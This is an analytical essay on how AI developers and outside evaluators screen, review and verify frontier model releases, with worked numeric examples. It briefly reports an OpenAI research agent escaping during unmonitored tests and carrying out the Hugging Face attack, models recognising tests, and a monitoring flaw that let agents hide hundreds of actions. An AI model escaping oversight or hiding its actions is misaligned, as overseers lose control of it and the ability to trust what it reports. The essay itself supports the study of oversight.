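A developer can fairly argue that it knows its models best. An official who had to classify every model from scratch would be slow and might make more mistakes. A compromise is to let the developer classify first and give an outsider the evidence and the power to overrule the developer. METR has much of the evidence at Anthropic, but it can only disagree publicly, not overrule the company.

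### Whether doubt counts as crossing the line

Suppose tests give clear evidence of danger for seven of 20 high-risk releases, unclear evidence for ten and no sign of danger for three. Then s is 0.35 if only clear evidence triggers a review, and 0.85 if unclear evidence does too.

With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI counted doubt about the model's cybersecurity skills but not doubt about its long-range autonomy.

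A rule that requires review whenever developers cannot rule out a dangerous capability may soon apply to every new model, because developers can rule out less as models become too capable for the available tests. The rule would then no longer separate dangerous models from minor ones, and reviewers would have less time for each. It therefore works only while developers keep building tests hard enough to clear some models.

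Safety cases go further than counting doubt as a reason for review, because they move the burden of proof to those who want to proceed. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. An ordinary threshold lets a release go ahead unless someone shows that the model has exceeded it. If a company must have an approved safety case to launch, missing evidence delays the release until someone shows that it is safe enough. This mainly raises c, the chance that a timely review changes the outcome, because reviewers no longer have to prove danger before asking for changes.

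Developers can argue that the model lacks the ability to cause the harm, that safeguards would prevent the harm anyway, or that the model is unlikely to attempt it (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). Claims about inability get weaker as models improve, and claims about a model's intentions depend on tests that the model may recognise as tests.

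OpenAI now wants structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that every OpenAI research job in which a model acts as an agent must be linked to an approved safety case. Control Room, the system OpenAI built to stop research jobs quickly, checks whether a job may continue each time the job requests output from a model. If Control Room breaks down, it denies all requests. Control Room is therefore a technical gate, since a job without authorisation gets no output.

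The developer both writes the safety case and approves it, so it may not look hard for flaws if it wants to proceed. OpenAI's safety case for the agent that escaped in September was wrong about internet access, but it was still useful because it did not rely on that assumption alone.

### A route for hazards that no threshold lists

Screening can flag only the dangers it covers, so a catch-all route to review also raises s. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview even though its scaling policy had no threshold for cyber operations. xAI's leaders did not step in before users began making sexualised images with Grok. In both cases, the outcome depended on whether leaders chose to act on a hazard outside their framework.

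A catch-all reporting route would make review of high-risk releases depend less on luck. Any employee or outside tester could report a serious hazard, and a named official would have to answer in writing before launch. Developers have made little progress on even the first step, looking for such hazards. All twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues examined scored 10% or less on commitments to find new kinds of risk.

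A catch-all may be too vague to enforce, since a company could claim to have considered everything. Staff who disliked a product could also use the procedure to delay it. But outsiders could at least check whether the company had recorded and answered each concern, which is a more modest duty than foreseeing every danger.

### Checks at several stages and after major changes

Earlier checks raise t, the chance that a review happens in time. They also cover dangers that arise without a release, which reach doesn't count. Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview for 24 hours before wide internal use. By contrast, the OpenAI research model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack escaped during unmonitored tests.

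A review also goes out of date, so a large gain in a model's ability, a new tool or a much wider group of users should each prompt another one. Boeing's changes to its flight-control system should likewise have prompted a new review.

Several checks are much better than one only if they fail for different reasons. If each of three checks has a 50% chance of catching a fault and the checks are independent, together they catch it 87.5% of the time. If all three rely on the same test, and the model can fool it, the second and third add almost nothing. OpenAI is therefore right to vary its methods between stages. OpenAI says it also measures how reliably its monitors detect unsafe behaviour, during training and before deployment.

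More checks take time, and OpenAI acknowledges that its new requirements slow its releases. Extra checks can also make reviewers less careful, because each may assume that someone at another stage will catch what they miss.

### Authority to stop a release

The Federal Trade Commission forced buyers to sell clinics in most of the reported dialysis mergers that posed the greatest threat to competition, whereas OpenAI launched its GPT-4o update despite its expert testers' doubts. The commission had better measurements, but it also had legal power over companies that disagreed with it, and such power raises c.

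A reviewer's approval is harder to skip if the system cannot run without it. Formal authority alone does not always prevent a company from skipping review. Microsoft reportedly ran its India test without the joint safety board's clearance.

OpenAI's advisory group can only make recommendations about launches, but the company has proposed stronger powers over training. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, OpenAI's September guidelines call for several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, to review each safety case, and any of them could veto the training run. Under the guidelines, the managers in charge of the run would also be held accountable for the safety case in their performance reviews.

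Vetoes also stop safe projects. If each of three managers wrongly blocked 5% of safe training runs, independently of the others, together they would block about 14%. A reviewer who is blamed for accidents but gets no credit for useful products has an incentive to be too cautious. Delays can also reduce safety, since defenders also use models such as GPT-6 Astra to find and repair flaws.

### Outside verification

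Letting an outsider see the evidence raises s by making it harder for a developer to misclassify a model, and raises c by making it harder to dismiss a reviewer's findings. METR had read Anthropic's unredacted risk report when it questioned the company's position on automated research, and Anthropic declared the automated research threshold met five days later. When OpenAI interpreted its framework narrowly for GPT-5.3-Codex, no outsider could settle whether that interpretation was correct before launch.

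In September 2026, both companies promised to let evaluators work inside them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information would help attackers or is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore shows it to evaluators, who publish their evidence and conclusions.

The two sides disagreed about what evaluators could publish. As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict editorial control, according to people quoted in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators might take trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic said this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports.

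Anthropic gave METR the broadest access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. The METR employees cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Other evaluators have less freedom. For example, SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

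OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table compares their terms with METR's at Anthropic.

| Evaluator | Access | Subject | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff, with access close to that of employees | Risks, incidents and company practices | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question |
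| METR at OpenAI | Model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | After OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months; selected models, data and employees | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
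| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks; a handful of models, at least one of them internal | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Nothing about internal-only models; OpenAI can request redactions |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Internal models and training runs | Finding and correcting faults during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

Sam Altman had promised "employee-like access", but OpenAI's terms provide less. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve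 OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to terms quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. This protects OpenAI from rumours but also gives it some control over the testimony most likely to embarrass it.

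The evaluators can tell readers about some of these limits. Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Transluce will list the access it asked for and whether OpenAI granted it. It will also give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

The results so far concern safeguards and classifications more than releases. Before the November agreements, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's internal monitoring. They found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had repaired every flaw affecting the safeguards in use, but the evaluators had not verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary, and the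 evaluators had no right to disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack was also limited. The researchers had six days on site and so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. They acknowledged that these agents had much worse judgement than human researchers, as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports.

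OpenAI's four new agreements are too recent to have produced findings. Apollo says OpenAI has narrowed its pilot, which might leave the pilot's main questions unanswered (EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026)).

thezvi argues that none of the four assessments covers the main job of an outside evaluator, which is to check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Illinois's compulsory yearly audits will address that question from 2028, though not whether a company's framework is strict enough. OpenAI's assessors can study a model's behaviour in more depth, but only while OpenAI allows it.

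This dependence is the main weakness of the current arrangements. Anthropic and OpenAI choose who examines them, and an evaluator that hopes to be invited back has a reason to be lenient. Transluce is not taking payment from OpenAI. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture, another of its evaluators, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic concedes that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation.

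Common standards might help. thezvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, but a body run by the companies could still write lenient rules. The published terms also don't give any of these evaluators the power to delay a release.

### Costs that rise in steps

If crossing the threshold triggers one large cost, a developer has a strong reason to find that its model falls just below it. In the declaration model described earlier, declaring the large release cost $200 million and staying silent had an expected cost of $150 million, so the developer stayed silent. Suppose the same requirements came in ten steps of $20 million each. Understating the model's danger by one step would save only $20 million. Even if exposure cost $200 million instead of $1 billion, a 15% chance of exposure would make the expected cost $30 million, so the developer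 would declare and s would rise.

Merger control uses a single sharp threshold, and acquisitions that shut down competing drug projects clustered just below it. By contrast, OpenAI added safeguards to GPT-6 Astra in stages before it formally designated the model as Critical. Its framework prescribed a full halt, so the gradual response came from how OpenAI applied the rule.

In a stepped system, every step may be too small to matter. Anthropic made it easier to declare that a model had crossed its research threshold, partly by dropping the automatic pause, which may have lowered c even as it raised s. A stepped system still needs a top step that requires the developer to stop.

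### What framework ratings can show

Many of these features appear in companies' written frameworks. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored twelve of these frameworks from 0 to 100% on 65 weighted criteria drawn from practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they decide who is responsible.

Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. The gap between the median and combined best practice was widest for governance, at 20% versus 75%. Companies could therefore improve their rules on authority and oversight by adopting practices that already exist.

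The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, since aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their methods. But some of the gaps match failures described earlier. It was often unclear who made the final decision or could veto it, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. Many commitments used phrases such as "may consider", which make it hard to tell whether a company has kept its word.

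These scores measure what companies promise, so a company with careful staff and a short document could score lower than one that ignores its detailed document. Companies also get credit for having a threshold even if it is too high to catch anything. SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, helped write the framework of G42, which came third, but SaferAI disclosed this and published its reasoning for every score.

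xAI had the second-highest score for describing how catastrophic harm could come about. It nevertheless released its Grok 4 model without a model card, despite having committed itself to sharing test results. Anthropic had the best overall score, but its framework was not what kept Mythos Preview from the public. A good written framework is therefore no evidence that review has changed a release. To show that, a company would have to record what it planned to launch before the review and what it launched afterwards.

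Such records are scarce across the industry. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment, found that the effectiveness of current risk management practices remains uncertain.

### Would it be better to review everything?

If a company reviewed every release, screening would miss no high-risk ones, and s would be 1. But reviewers' time is limited. Suppose a company has 400 reviewer-days a year for 1,000 releases, 20 of them high-risk, and longer reviews are more likely to change the outcome. The chances in the table are invented.

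| Cases reviewed | Days for each | High-risk releases among them | Chance of changing a high-risk outcome | High-risk outcomes changed | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.4 | 20 | 5% | 1 | 5% |
| 110 | 3.6 | 12 | 40% | 4.8 | 24% |
| 40 | 10 | 6 | 60% | 3.6 | 18% |

Reviewing every release does worst here because it leaves less than half a day for each, which is enough to run automated tests but not to arrange laboratory studies or search for new jailbreaks. Reviewing only 40 cases allows much deeper work but misses 14 of the high-risk releases.

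The best number of reviews depends on how quickly a review's value grows with the time spent on it. If most serious faults took a week to find, a 3.6-day review might change only 20% of high-risk outcomes. Reach would then fall to 12% with 110 reviews, and reviewing 40 cases would be better. Dialysis mergers are the opposite case, because officials can assess each one quickly.

Better screening can matter more than the number of reviews. If the 40 reviews included 12 high-risk releases instead of six, reach would double to 36%. But careful screening takes time. Spending a tenth of a day on each of the 1,000 releases would use 100 days and leave enough for 30 reviews of ten days each. If those 30 included ten high-risk releases, reviewers would change six outcomes, for a reach of 30%.

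### Random checks below the line

A company that reviews only flagged releases cannot calculate s, because it does not know how many high-risk releases it missed. It can estimate that number by fully reviewing a random sample of the releases that screening cleared. In the example with 110 reviews, screening clears 890 releases, eight of them high-risk. Suppose reviewers check a tenth of the cleared releases, or 89, and find one that is high-risk. They would then estimate that screening missed ten. Since screening caught 12, they would estimate s at 12/22, or 55%, close to the true figure of 60%.

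One sample can easily mislead, because a random tenth has about a 43% chance of containing none of the eight. Finding none would show, with 95% confidence, only that screening had missed fewer than about 28. The checks would also use most of the annual budget, since 89 reviews of 3.6 days each would take about 320 days. Shorter checks would take less time but might overlook the same faults as the original screening.

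Reviewers can find more missed releases with the same effort by sampling more heavily where mistakes are likely. Suppose six of the eight missed releases are among the 100 that came closest to the threshold. Reviewers could check half of those 100 and 5% of the other 790, about 90 releases in all. The chance of finding none of the eight would fall to about 1%. To estimate how many high-risk releases were missed in total, they would count each one found near the threshold as two and each one found elsewhere as 20.

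Sampling releases near the threshold works poorly for hazards that no threshold covers, because a release can be dangerous in a way that screening didn't measure and still appear far below the threshold. Some checks should therefore remain fully random, and someone other than the original screeners should do them.

Leading AI developers launch few major models each year, so they can review all of those closely. Random checks are better suited to their many small updates, internal uses and new connections to outside tools. If staff know that an independent reviewer may examine any release they have cleared, misclassifying one also becomes riskier for them, even in a year when the sample is too small to give a good estimate of s.
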